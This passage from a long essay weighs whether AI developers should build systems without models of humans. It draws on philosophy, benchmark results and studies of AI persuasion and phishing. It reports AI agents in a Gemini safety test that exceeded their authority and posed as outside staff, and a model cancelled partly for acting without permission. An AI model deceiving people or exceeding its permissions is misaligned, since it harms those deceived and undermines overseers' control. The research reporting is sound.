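The audience at the 2021 conversation tried to find a plausible story and mostly failed. One participant suggested that somebody who invented nuclear weapons in 1800 could surely have gained a strategic advantage from them. Shah doubted that this would be easy for anyone who wasn't already a major power. Another participant pointed out that whoever took control would still have to make AI safe afterwards. As a concrete example, Garrabrant offered a self-described silly plan to use a science-only system to develop enormous computers and brain scanning, then run a vast number of simulated people who consult one another about hard questions.

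Shah's comment strongly supports the premise that a restrained developer can't stop its rivals, but it gives much weaker support to the conclusion that restraint is pointless. Shah was asking when *research* on avoiding human models would be especially valuable, and reasonably answered that this would take an unusual future. A company deciding what to build can justify restraint under less unusual conditions. In the three-developer example, restraint lowers the total risk by 6.5 points without a pivotal act or an agreement, because there is one fewer dangerous system.

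Garrabrant replied in 2021 that a small chance of success is enough. The approach depends on three claims: that people can build an AI system that does powerful scientific work without human models, that this would be safer than the alternatives, and that such a system would be sufficient to save the world. Garrabrant thought all three were likely enough to be true together to deserve a lot of attention. If each had a 30% chance given the ones before it (these numbers are invented too), the chance of all three being true would be about 3%. That could easily be worth some researchers' time, especially as most work on AI safety was moving towards human models and few people were looking at the alternative.

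Shah was only somewhat more pessimistic than Garrabrant about each of the three claims, and they disagreed more about the alternative. Shah thought human oversight of AI systems that do model people had a good chance of working, perhaps more than a hundred times the chance of the science-only plan. Shah therefore preferred a plan that was likely to work and could halve the risk. Garrabrant saw no plan that was likely to work, which makes an unexplored one more attractive.

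The small-chance reply works better for research than for company policy. A research field can assign a few people to an approach that will probably fail while everyone else continues other work, but a company that adopts the restriction applies it to everything it builds. If the hope of a pivotal act is the only argument for the restriction, a 3% chance is a weak case to put to a board of directors. A better defence is that the company no longer adds to the risk itself, which holds even if it can't prevent a catastrophe alone.

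According to a summary of the conversation, Shah also conceded that it is worth steering AI towards tasks that need little human modeling, such as physics and engineering, and away from tasks such as sales and marketing, though Shah regarded this as largely separate from technical safety research. This counts against treating restraint as all or nothing, because no developer needs a decisive lead to do it. A company can decline to build a persuasion product, or a funder can pay for materials science instead, and each such decision removes some human modeling even if no one ever performs a pivotal act.

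### Inventions that help rivals

A restrained developer might also make its rivals more dangerous by doing useful science. Hubinger requires every proposal for safe AI to improve on what would have happened anyway. A developer that does nothing causes no catastrophe, but it leaves everybody else's risk unchanged. STEM AI could reduce that risk. Protein folding or nanotechnology might bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI, and the developer might use those gains to secure a decisive strategic advantage and invest heavily in aligning other systems.

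The same inventions could also make advanced AI easier for everyone to build, which is the "vulnerable world" that Hubinger warns about. Suppose a science-only system designs a chip that halves the cost of training. If its developer sells the chip, every rival can afford a larger human-modeling system sooner. In the three-developer example, this could also raise the rivals' risks from 10% to 14%, even if no customers leave.

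This worry is easy to overstate, because a human-modeling system with the same scientific ability could design the same chip. The difference is that STEM AI would not also help with alignment. The developer also has some control over what the system works on. Hubinger suggests concentrating on applications that might assist alignment, such as whole-brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a brain on a computer), though it is unclear how far that is possible or how much it would help. A simpler precaution would be to work on medicines and avoid chips. That gives up a profitable market, but a company that has given up human models for safety has already accepted the principle of making such sacrifices.

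### "If I don't, someone else will"

If a developer's restraint really would not change the outcome, is it acceptable for that developer to build a human-modeling system? The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper on the claim that "it makes no difference whether or not I do it", which appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this research but says, correctly, that someone else would otherwise take the job. Glover points out that the same argument would excuse contract killers and torturers, since somebody else can always be found to do their work. He also thinks the argument is surprisingly hard to refute for anyone who judges acts by their consequences.

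Glover separates the claim that an act makes no difference from the claim that it makes only a small one, and is much more critical of the second. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each takes one villager's plate of a hundred beans. The next week they have moral qualms, so each bandit takes a single bean from every plate instead. No bandit has noticeably harmed any villager, yet the villagers are just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a share of the total harm. By the same reasoning, a developer that adds a few percentage points to a global risk can't excuse itself by saying that the rest of the risk is much larger.

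Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for an ethics course, explains Glover's view that an act isn't wrong if it truly makes no difference. Glover thinks this is rarely true of a scientist who takes a weapons job that someone else would otherwise take, because the choice has side effects. The scientist could spend the time on something more useful, which the next applicant might not have done. Taking the job makes weapons research more respectable among colleagues, while refusing it on principle slightly discredits the research. A scientist who refuses can also campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. Glover admits that these effects won't always be decisive. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might have better reasons to accept than to refuse, whereas a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter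 a great deal. A leading AI company's refusal could matter for the same reason, because people notice what it won't build.

The excuse that someone else will do it is also weaker for AI than for the weapons job. If the scientist turns down that job, another applicant gets it. AI developers work side by side, so when one gives up human models, no vacancy opens up. Its rivals may pick up some of its customers, but in the three-developer example they would have to take on 7.5 of the 8 points of risk before the excuse held in the relevant sense.

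Some people would refuse the weapons job whatever the calculation showed. Glover calls their position the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that a lie may come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Bernard Williams had defended something similar with the story of a traveller who finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The soldiers offer to free nineteen if he shoots one himself. Williams thought it far from obvious that he should accept, and argued that a person who weighs the horror of killing as just another unpleasant feeling loses his integrity. Glover replies that people can decide on reflection that a strong feeling is a poor guide without losing their integrity, as an atheist does who still feels guilty about missing church. He also thinks that refusing to take part can be self-indulgent when other people suffer as a result.

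The two versions of the argument against restraint differ in whether restraint harms other people. If giving up human models has no effect on the total risk, a developer that gives them up on principle harms nobody except perhaps its own shareholders. If giving them up raises the total risk, the developer is in the traveller's position, and other people bear the added risk.

Fairness adds little to the case for restraint here. A person who benefits from other people's efforts may owe a share of the work, even when the work would get done anyway. Glover accepts this for pushing a car, where anyone who drops out makes it harder for the rest, but not for voting, where staying at home burdens nobody. The obvious reply, given in Pomona College's notes, is that someone who cares about fairness thinks free-riding is bad whether or not it burdens anyone. Either way, the duty depends on other people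 already doing their part. A developer whose rivals all use human models isn't free-riding on anyone's restraint, though it would be if they stopped using them and it continued.

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in an earlier book that people should sometimes consider what they do together instead of each act alone. If two men shoot someone at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him, neither man made a difference on his own, but together they killed him. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), he took this back and argued that it is enough to judge individual acts by their consequences. He compares outcomes to heights on a map, with better outcomes higher. The two gunmen are in a flat valley, where neither can reach higher ground by moving alone. In other cases, two people are on a low peak. Both could be better off on a higher one, but if only one of them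 moves, things get worse. A developer whose restraint is pointless is much like someone in the flat valley, and one whose restraint would backfire is much like someone on the low peak.

When two people could improve an outcome only by both changing what they do, Parfit thinks each should stay put if the other will, because the other's choice is part of the circumstances. He accepts that each may act rightly while the two together act wrongly. So he would not tell a developer to give up human models if doing so really made a catastrophe more likely.

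But Parfit's account also makes this hard to use as an excuse. On his account, what people ought to do depends on the expected results of their acts, with each possible effect weighted by its chance. An act can therefore be right even though it will probably change nothing. In the three-developer example, restraint most likely makes no difference, but it is still worth 6.5 points. People must also have reason to believe the chances they rely on, and in Parfit's view an unreasonable belief can't justify an act. A company therefore needs evidence if it claims that its rivals would take on nearly all of the danger it gave up, and it has an obvious financial interest in believing that claim.

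## What the restriction costs in capability and use

A developer can accept that giving up human models would lower the total risk and still decide against it, because advanced AI might take longer to build without human text and feedback, or the finished system might be unable to do most of what people want from it. Hubinger calls the first issue *training competitiveness*, meaning whether a team with a reasonable lead could use a method without losing all of that lead. The second is *performance competitiveness*, meaning whether the finished system would do the work people want advanced AI to do.

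A method can pass one test and fail the other. A company might train an excellent theorem prover for less than its rivals spend on a chatbot, but find few customers for it. Another might build a system that learns everything from scratch and is as versatile as any rival's, but finish it ten years too late. The training test also assumes that the developer has a lead over its rivals, but Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

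In 2020 Hubinger was unsure whether STEM AI would be competitive in either training or performance. Its training competitiveness depended on how difficult science and mathematics would be for machine learning compared with areas such as language and robotics. Researchers had made progress on proving theorems and predicting protein shapes, but nobody knew whether their methods would scale to hard problems. Performance was one of the biggest obstacles, because restricting a system to STEM problems could "massively limit" its uses. That would be a problem for a developer that wanted to sell a general office assistant, though perhaps not for one that mainly wanted cures and new materials.

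### Shah's argument from information

Shah's 2019 comment on Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal gives a general reason to expect a performance handicap:

1. An AI system could behave in an enormous number of ways, and people want only a few of them.
2. Picking out those few takes information. Each bit of information about what people want halves the number of behaviours still in the running.
3. The system has to interpret those bits correctly. "Other things equal, change as little as possible" is a useful hint, but a system that treats it as its whole instruction will never do anything.
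4. The most useful systems will therefore be the ones that get and correctly interpret the most bits, and that behave sensibly about whatever is still uncertain.
5. A system that knows in detail what people want understands people very well, so it can model them, even if nobody built a human model into it.
6. Keeping human models out therefore means giving the system fewer bits. It will be less useful, and in some areas it will hit an artificial ceiling.

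Some invented numbers show how quickly missing bits add up. Suppose there are $2^{20}$ ways to do a job (about a million) and 16 of them would satisfy the owner. Narrowing the field to those 16 takes 16 bits. A system that has only 10 bits is left with

$$\frac{2^{20}}{2^{10}} = 1024$$

candidates, and if it picks one at random, the owner will be satisfied one time in 64. Shah compares the Siri of 2019, a voice assistant that probably ran on hand-written rules, with Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*.

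The fifth step is weak because a lot of information about what people want isn't information about people. An engineer who writes that a bridge must carry 40 tonnes rules out most possible bridges, and a system can use that requirement without knowing anything about drivers. The restriction limits a system less on tasks where people can write down more of the information it needs without referring to people.

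For some tasks, developers can write down every requirement a solution must meet. One example is proving a conjecture stated in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Finding a proof may be extremely hard because almost every possible text fails to prove the conjecture. But the statement and Lean's rules already determine which texts count as proofs, and a model of anyone's wishes would add nothing to that. People still have to choose a conjecture worth proving and make sure that the formal statement means what they intended.

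People also have to read the result. When OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results in October 2026, it promised to improve the citations, exposition and presentation of future papers (OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Lean can't check any of these. Whether a proof is clear depends on what its readers already know, so even in mathematics the restriction makes an AI's work less clear, though not less correct.

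Suppose a landlord uses a system without human models to write a letter telling tenants that they must move out for six months of repairs. The landlord can specify the dates, the compensation and the length, but thousands of letters would meet those requirements, including some that would make the tenants call a lawyer. The system can't apply a further rule such as "don't sound threatening", because that depends on how readers will react. The landlord could supply the missing information by choosing among drafts. Picking the best of 1,024 letters supplies 10 bits, but reading that many takes much longer than writing one.

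Shah's argument therefore holds for the letter but mostly fails for the proof. Shah named a similar possible exception, narrow tools with clear formal specifications, but expected their usefulness to have an upper limit too.

### Systems that learned without people

The clearest evidence that a system can do better without human data comes from the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict moves from human games and then improved by playing against itself. A year later, AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules. After three days of self-play, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. DeepMind also trained a comparable network on human games, which predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but lost to it.

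Go is an unusually easy case because a computer can play millions of games against itself and use the rules to determine who won. Donald Hobson, an audience member at the 2021 conversation between Shah and Garrabrant, pointed out that these methods suit problems that brute force could solve with unlimited computing power. Developing a new drug is different because part of the answer comes from laboratory experiments.

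AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence, shows another way to do without human models. It learned from structures that laboratories had measured over decades, and by 2020 many of its predictions were about as accurate as experiments. People took the measurements, but the data describe molecules and contain almost no information about how people think. AlphaFold is near the bottom of Shah's scale of human modeling, but it does only one job.

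In 2021 Shah and Garrabrant disagreed about how far AI's successes without human models would generalise. Shah agreed that AI could do some superhuman science without them, citing AlphaFold, but would have bet against training a system to do good scientific reasoning *in general* without them, because learning to reason from people seemed so much easier than discovering it through something like evolution. Garrabrant wasn't convinced that AI could learn so much from people.

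A small recent project, AlexNot, gives Garrabrant's side some support. It is a puzzle-solver with no neural network and no training on text, and it searches for short programs that explain the examples it has seen. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger report that it solved 13.33% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning, for $0.000035 each, and that people can read all of its reasoning. Combined with the neural system that won the benchmark's 2025 contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. The same approach rediscovered known differential equations from noisy data. AlexNot does a lot of reasoning for very little money, but it is far from a general scientist. Case and Danger don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI, and they took some of AlexNot's built-in assumptions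 from research on human cognition.

### What happened in mathematics

Mathematics is the best place to test Shah's bet, since a proof checker can reward a system without human judgment. In early 2024, the loss of capability from the restriction looked tolerable there. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry learned from about 100 million artificial examples, with no human demonstrations, and solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads. That summer its successor and another specialised system, AlphaProof, together scored 28 of 42 points at the Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. People had to translate the contest problems by hand into Lean, the formal language AlphaProof used. DeepMind had also built AlphaProof from a pretrained language model, so the system still depended on human text.

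General models overtook the specialized ones in 2025, when an OpenAI system reached a gold-medal score at the Olympiad. The system read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI researchers told Scientific American about their decision to use a general-purpose system and described a "mad dash" in the months before the contest.

In May 2026 another OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős had conjectured that among $n$ points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than $n$. The model found arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs for a fixed $\delta$ above zero, and the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. According to OpenAI (2026), this was a general-purpose reasoning model that the company had not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this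 problem. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* also describes it as a large language model trained for general reasoning.

By the summer, ordinary chat products could do some of this work. OpenAI's then-unreleased model Astra solved ten major open mathematics problems. A commentator quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* noted that two other models, Sol and Fable, had since proved one of the results in their chat interfaces. In September an internal OpenAI system resolved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that smooth fluid motion can break down in finite time (OpenAI, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the proof took about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra spent another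 17 formalising and checking it in Lean.

The October release was larger and much cheaper per result. OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to an internal model and published results on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of these results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases, and that 42% came with a complete Lean certificate. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved about 234 problems, or 6% of those posed. An average result used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

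Mathematics is where a narrow system should have the best chance of keeping up, but the leading results there now come from companies whose models learn from human writing and human approval. This weakens the case that STEM AI could compete and seems to support Shah's prediction.

But this doesn't show that human models *cause* the mathematical ability, because the general systems also had more computing power and more engineers. Developers might also be able to separate the mathematics in human writing from the evidence of how people think and feel. The unit distance proof used algebraic number theory, which specialists knew well but nobody expected to matter for a question about points in a plane. A system could learn that theory from textbooks and journals without reading any personal conversations. It would still learn how mathematicians write, so it would model humans more than AlphaGo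 Zero did, but far less than a chatbot does.

The restriction has a strict form, which excludes everything people have written, and a looser one, which allows technical writing. AI results in mathematics since 2024 suggest that the strict form greatly reduces capability. They provide much less evidence about the looser form, because nobody seems to have trained a system on technical material alone at anything like the scale of the leading general models.

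Outsiders can't settle the matter by looking at the successful systems either. OpenAI's October announcement doesn't explain how the company trained its model. Willison also quotes the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on problems related to Navier–Stokes and had put his drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. He says OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data, but didn't answer when he asked again about training.

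### Training on data that nobody wrote

Researchers have recently run controlled experiments on replacing some human text with artificial data, mostly because text is running short. Their results are also relevant to whether a developer that trains on less human text can compete.

The most optimistic results come from *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026). A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change step by step according to a fixed local rule. Lee and colleagues used 12-by-12 grids with ten possible states per cell and a new random rule for each run, so a model could predict the next grid only by working out the rule. They trained language models on 164 million tokens of these patterns before the usual training on text. The models were small by current standards, with between 400 million and 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

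The warm-up lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by up to about 6%, and the models learned up to 1.6 times as fast. It even worked better than a warm-up on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. Gains in reasoning were smaller. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share of problems solved within 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. Lee and colleagues hope eventually to do all pretraining on artificial data and then add a small, carefully chosen amount of human text. That would strongly appeal to a developer that wanted few human models.

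Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, then found that much of the advantage depends on how training starts. They reproduced a 5.4% gain under the original settings. When they chose a better spread for the model's random starting values, both methods improved, but ordinary training improved more and the gap closed. They also compared the methods using equal amounts of computation. Devoting 1% to 10% of it to artificial data never beat training only on human text, even when they had just 100 million tokens of text and had to repeat them many times. When they added artificial data without reducing the training on text, it helped models that saw 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the benefit was gone by 1 billion. The models also tended to forget what they had learned from the artificial data once training on text began.

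Stern and colleagues' comparison is the fairer one for a developer with limited resources, so this line of work currently offers such a developer little hope of replacing human text. But it is a poor test of the human-model restriction, because both teams still used human text for nearly all of the training. In the largest run by Lee and colleagues, the model trained on 164 million artificial tokens, less than 0.2% of the total, before training on 98 billion tokens of web text. Both teams also scored their models mainly on how well they predict what people write. A system has to learn a good deal about people to do well on that measure, so a system without human models should score badly.

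Non-linguistic data isn't always free of human influence. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) tests training on artificial grammars, cellular automata, music and protein sequences before training on language. The grammars take their rules from a collection of English sentences, and people compose music for other people. Only the automata and the proteins would clearly belong in a strictly human-free training set. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) uses data from simple algorithms, partly as a complement to ordinary data, and finds that it can teach skills that ordinary data does not, with benefits that last through later training. A developer following the looser form of the restriction could combine such data with technical writing.

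A better experiment would give two systems the same computing budget and train one on general text and the other on formal mathematics, simulations, laboratory measurements and perhaps technical papers. Researchers would then score both on new theorems and engineering problems, but not on web text. Until somebody does this at a large scale, it is plausible that the restricted training data handicaps a system in science, but the effect is unmeasured.

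### Learning from experience

Some well-funded developers are working on the assumption that human text won't take AI much further. Ineffable Intelligence, David Silver's company, raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, according to a brief on a Chinese financial news site (中财网, 2026, *DeepMind六将加盟AI实验室 强化学习冲刺超级智能*). It hopes to reach superintelligence with the methods DeepMind used for game-playing systems (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Adshead calls it an "anti-LLM" (large language model) developer (2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*).

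Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, started Oak Lab in July to build AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts of power (Constantin, 2026, in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). Sutton and co-founder Khurram Javed want agents that learn continually from their own experience "rather than from us", in the words of Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. They also call synthetic data a big mistake, because they think the real world is far too complex for any simulator.

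These companies show that a developer can turn away from human text and still raise money, but their funding doesn't show that the approach works. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026) reports that Sutton admitted in a July talk that the design behind Oak Lab can't be built yet and that general AI may take 5, 10 or even 20 years. That is a severe training handicap for a company whose rivals are months away. Hubinger had a similar worry about reinforcement learning in 2020, because collecting experience in a complicated environment takes a lot of resources and systems learn little from each piece of it, compared with predicting text. Hubinger added that the comparison wouldn't matter if predicting text couldn't produce powerful AI at all. Recent results in mathematics make it harder to believe that predicting text has that limit.

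Neither Oak Lab nor Ineffable is trying to avoid human models. In the same talk, Sutton said a proper model of the world should be able to answer questions such as "If I take this job, will I be happy?" A system that could answer that for a person would have a rich human model, no matter where it learned that model.

### How much present work needs a model of people

How well an AI without human models could compete on performance depends on what people use AI for. Chatterji and colleagues, in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), sorted about a million messages sent between May 2024 and June 2025. The uses that most plausibly need no model of people made up about 8% of messages: programming was about 4%, calculation about 3% and data analysis less than half a percent. Writing and practical guidance, which includes tutoring and health advice, each made up more than a quarter, and both depend heavily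 on what the reader knows and wants. Requests for information made up roughly another fifth. Some of these, such as looking up a boiling point, need no model of people, and if a system without human models could handle all of them, it could serve a little under 30% of messages.

Other products have a different mix of uses. Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 classed 36% of Claude.ai conversations, and 44% of the traffic from customers who connect their own software to Claude, as computer and mathematical tasks. A system without human models could therefore do much of Claude's work or hardly any of it, depending on how much coding requires a model of people.

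Coding tasks fall across most of Shah's scale. Writing a function that has a complete set of tests is close to proving a Lean theorem, because a computer can check the result. "Make the checkout page less confusing" is close to the letter to the tenants. Most requests probably fall between the two. Programmers leave a lot unsaid, existing code is full of names and comments written for other people, and an agent has to judge what the owner would let it change. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it acted without permission, so customers evidently care about an agent's ability to judge what it is allowed to do.

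As a rough illustration, if one coding request in four (an invented fraction) came with a specification complete enough that the AI needed no human models, about 9% of Claude.ai's conversations would qualify, and about 4% or 5% of ChatGPT's messages. If every coding request did, Claude.ai's share would be over a third. The usage figures are more than a year old, and they count messages, not the value or length of the work. A coding agent may spend hours on one request, so coding probably accounts for a larger share of computing than of messages.

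A developer could recover some of the lost uses by putting a person between the system and the customer. Hubinger, discussing a different design in which AI only improves people's understanding, says that keeping a human in the loop adds little burden when there are few decisions and each one matters a lot. An engineer could translate a client's wishes into loads, materials and costs, run the system and explain the design. Doing the same for millions of everyday emails would be impractical. A small language model could do the translating instead, but the developer would then be using a human-modeling system and would have to argue that it is too weak to be dangerous.

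### Revenue, research and power

The usage figures make a revenue disadvantage close to certain, at least in today's market. A developer with a strict human-model-free system couldn't serve most of what people now ask AI to do, so it would lose most of the business its rivals have now. It might earn the money back from medicines or materials, as Hubinger suggests, so the claim that it could never earn as much as its rivals is an assumption. But those products take years to reach customers, while subscriptions bring in money every month.

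Lost revenue also makes it harder to compete on training. A company that sells a general assistant can spread the cost of training over writing, coding, tutoring and other uses, and get mathematical ability almost as a by-product. A science-only developer has to recover the whole cost from science. So even if the two systems cost the same to train, the science-only developer could probably afford to train fewer.

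There is less evidence on how the restriction would affect the speed of research. Even researchers who are trying to do without human text rely on systems that learned from it. Stern and colleagues tuned their training runs with a language model, which they found needed fewer trials than a standard statistical method. Case and Danger used Claude to help with the code and research for AlexNot. So human-modeling systems do speed up AI research, and a developer that refused to use them would probably fall behind. But a developer that only refused to build them could still use a rival's coding assistant. This would reduce the handicap a good deal, though the developer would have to pay the rival and depend on it. Nobody has measured how much slower such a developer would be.

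People most often assume that the restriction is a handicap in military and political competition, though the evidence for this is weakest there. A state's engineers could use a science-only system to design aircraft, batteries or sensors, and the restriction would hinder them little if such systems turn out to be as good at engineering as general ones. It would hinder the state much more in reading an opponent's intentions, negotiating or influencing public opinion, which all depend on predicting people. It is not known how these effects would balance out in a real contest, or whether a restrained state could protect its citizens from a rival's more persuasive systems. A government would therefore be guessing if it rejected the restriction for fear of losing an arms race, or if it expected better engineering to make up for everything else.

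## Whether a restrained developer can defend against human-modeling rivals

If a developer or state gives up human models, rivals' systems can still model its employees, officials or voters as well as before. A rival might use its system to sway an election, defraud staff, negotiate a better deal or work out what a government is planning. Or the rival might lose control of its system, which could then deceive people without being told to.

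IT之家's *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026) describes a mild case of the second danger. In a safety test, AI agents exceeded their authority, and some posed as staff of an outside research institute to get information. The testers had set an impossible task and told the agents never to give up, so the test is weak evidence about ordinary use. But the institute hadn't built the agents and didn't know about the test, and no choice about its own AI would have kept it from becoming a target.

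Restraint gives some protection. If a developer's own system knows almost nothing about people, nobody can turn it against the developer's staff, and a thief doesn't get a system skilled at manipulating people.

### What persuasion trials have found

The largest trials come from the UK's AI Security Institute and its academic partners. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on conversations between 76,977 British adults and 19 language models, covering 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Models told simply to be persuasive moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a control condition. Telling them to provide facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points. In one of the three experiments, more than a third of the effect remained a month later.

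*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people across 18,978 conversations. AI beat elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters chose the issues and the researchers paid them to prepare. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

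These trials measure the effect of discussing a topic with an AI that is already trying to persuade the user, which may rarely happen in everyday use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and randomly assigned 3,160 American voters to different versions of it. For eight weeks, one version quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the policy question, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

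The quiet version had few opportunities to influence users. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site, 40% of its users never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. A rival that slants a popular chatbot may therefore achieve little, at least over two months and on one policy. A one-point shift could still decide a close election, and the experiment was too small to detect a shift that small. A rival that can draw an official into a long argument looks more dangerous.

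The results don't carry over easily to other kinds of influence. Google DeepMind ran nine studies with over 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India, in which it told AI to manipulate participants on subjects such as investments and dietary supplements. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that the AI was least effective on health, and that success in one area didn't predict success in another. None of these studies tested negotiation or intelligence work.

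### AI-written phishing

Phishing messages trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) sent emails to 101 volunteers. The click rate was 12% for ordinary scam emails and 54% for personalised ones, whether human experts or an automated AI tool had written them. But the volunteers had signed up for a study of targeted marketing emails, which may have made them more likely to click.

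Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a more realistic test on about 7,700 people at a university, as part of its security training. Personalised AI emails got 10.0% of recipients to click, compared with about 4% for generic emails. Hand-personalised emails got 24.2% to click, but the team sent only 100 of them and took nearly 12 hours to write them. The AI emails cost about three cents each.

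The team deliberately used small models that anyone can download and run privately, the largest with 14 billion parameters. An attacker can therefore already do this without a leading company's help, and a restriction on future advanced AI would leave those models available, even if every developer joined it.

### How much an attacker needs to know about the target

A persuasive AI doesn't seem to need a detailed model of the person it is talking to. In the 2025 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving the AI information about the participant added 0.43 points of persuasion on average and never more than one point. The number of factual claims mattered more, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

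Speed matters too. In the 2026 comparison by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Limited to human speed and length, the AI only tied with debaters given extra coaching. The evidence on personalisation isn't unanimous. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive.

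Personal details help more in phishing. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 American workers AI-written emails with up to four levels of detail about their workplace, job, duties and colleagues. Each added level made the emails 2.4 points more convincing on a 100-point scale and raised by 28% the odds that participants said they would click. Wrong or vague details made participants suspicious. They knew the emails were fake, so the study measured impressions rather than real clicks.

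More information about a target doesn't always help the attacker, either. In the university test, people with the most public information about them clicked about half as often as those with the least. Czybik and colleagues found that the models tended to paraphrase detailed profiles into vaguer messages, although prominent people may also be more careful.

Attackers therefore seem to need a good general model of how people read and argue, which any chatbot has, and a few facts like those in a staff directory. A restrained developer can remove some of those facts from its website, but this would do little against an AI that persuades by making many claims quickly.

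The same finding raises a doubt about the restriction. If a large number of plausible claims is enough to persuade people, a science-only system that knows little about its overseers might still persuade them with technical detail they can't check. The trials don't show this, because every AI in them had learned from human writing how to address a reader.

### What rivals do about manipulation themselves

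A restrained developer would be safer if its rivals limited how well their systems manipulate people, but the rivals don't agree on how to treat this risk. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework in 2025 and said it would no longer test models for this risk before release and would instead monitor their use afterwards. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called this a mistake because the models were becoming so persuasive. An unnamed safety researcher from outside OpenAI found it reasonable because tests before release measure this risk poorly. The experiment by Velez and colleagues partly supports both views, since a short trial can easily detect persuasive ability but may greatly overstate its effect in ordinary use.

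OpenAI returned manipulation to its formal risk documents on 28 May 2026, when it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), a separate framework explaining how it meets Californian and European rules. The framework lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It sets three capability tiers for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, and calls the company's approach "exploratory". OpenAI still prefers monitoring after release to testing before it, and still bases its handling of the most serious risks on its Preparedness Framework.

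Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety rules in September 2025. The April 2026 version, the newest that Google DeepMind listed in late July, keeps it. According to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably result. Google still tests for manipulation, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, includes an assessment with independent outside testing. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also covers harmful manipulation.

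Google's threshold is also exploratory, and Google recommends only moderately strong security for a model that reaches it, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. Google also warns that its security recommendations work only if the whole field adopts them. So even the developer with the clearer policy relies partly on the people its models might influence to defend themselves.

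### Defences that don't need a human model

Several useful defences work without any understanding of people:

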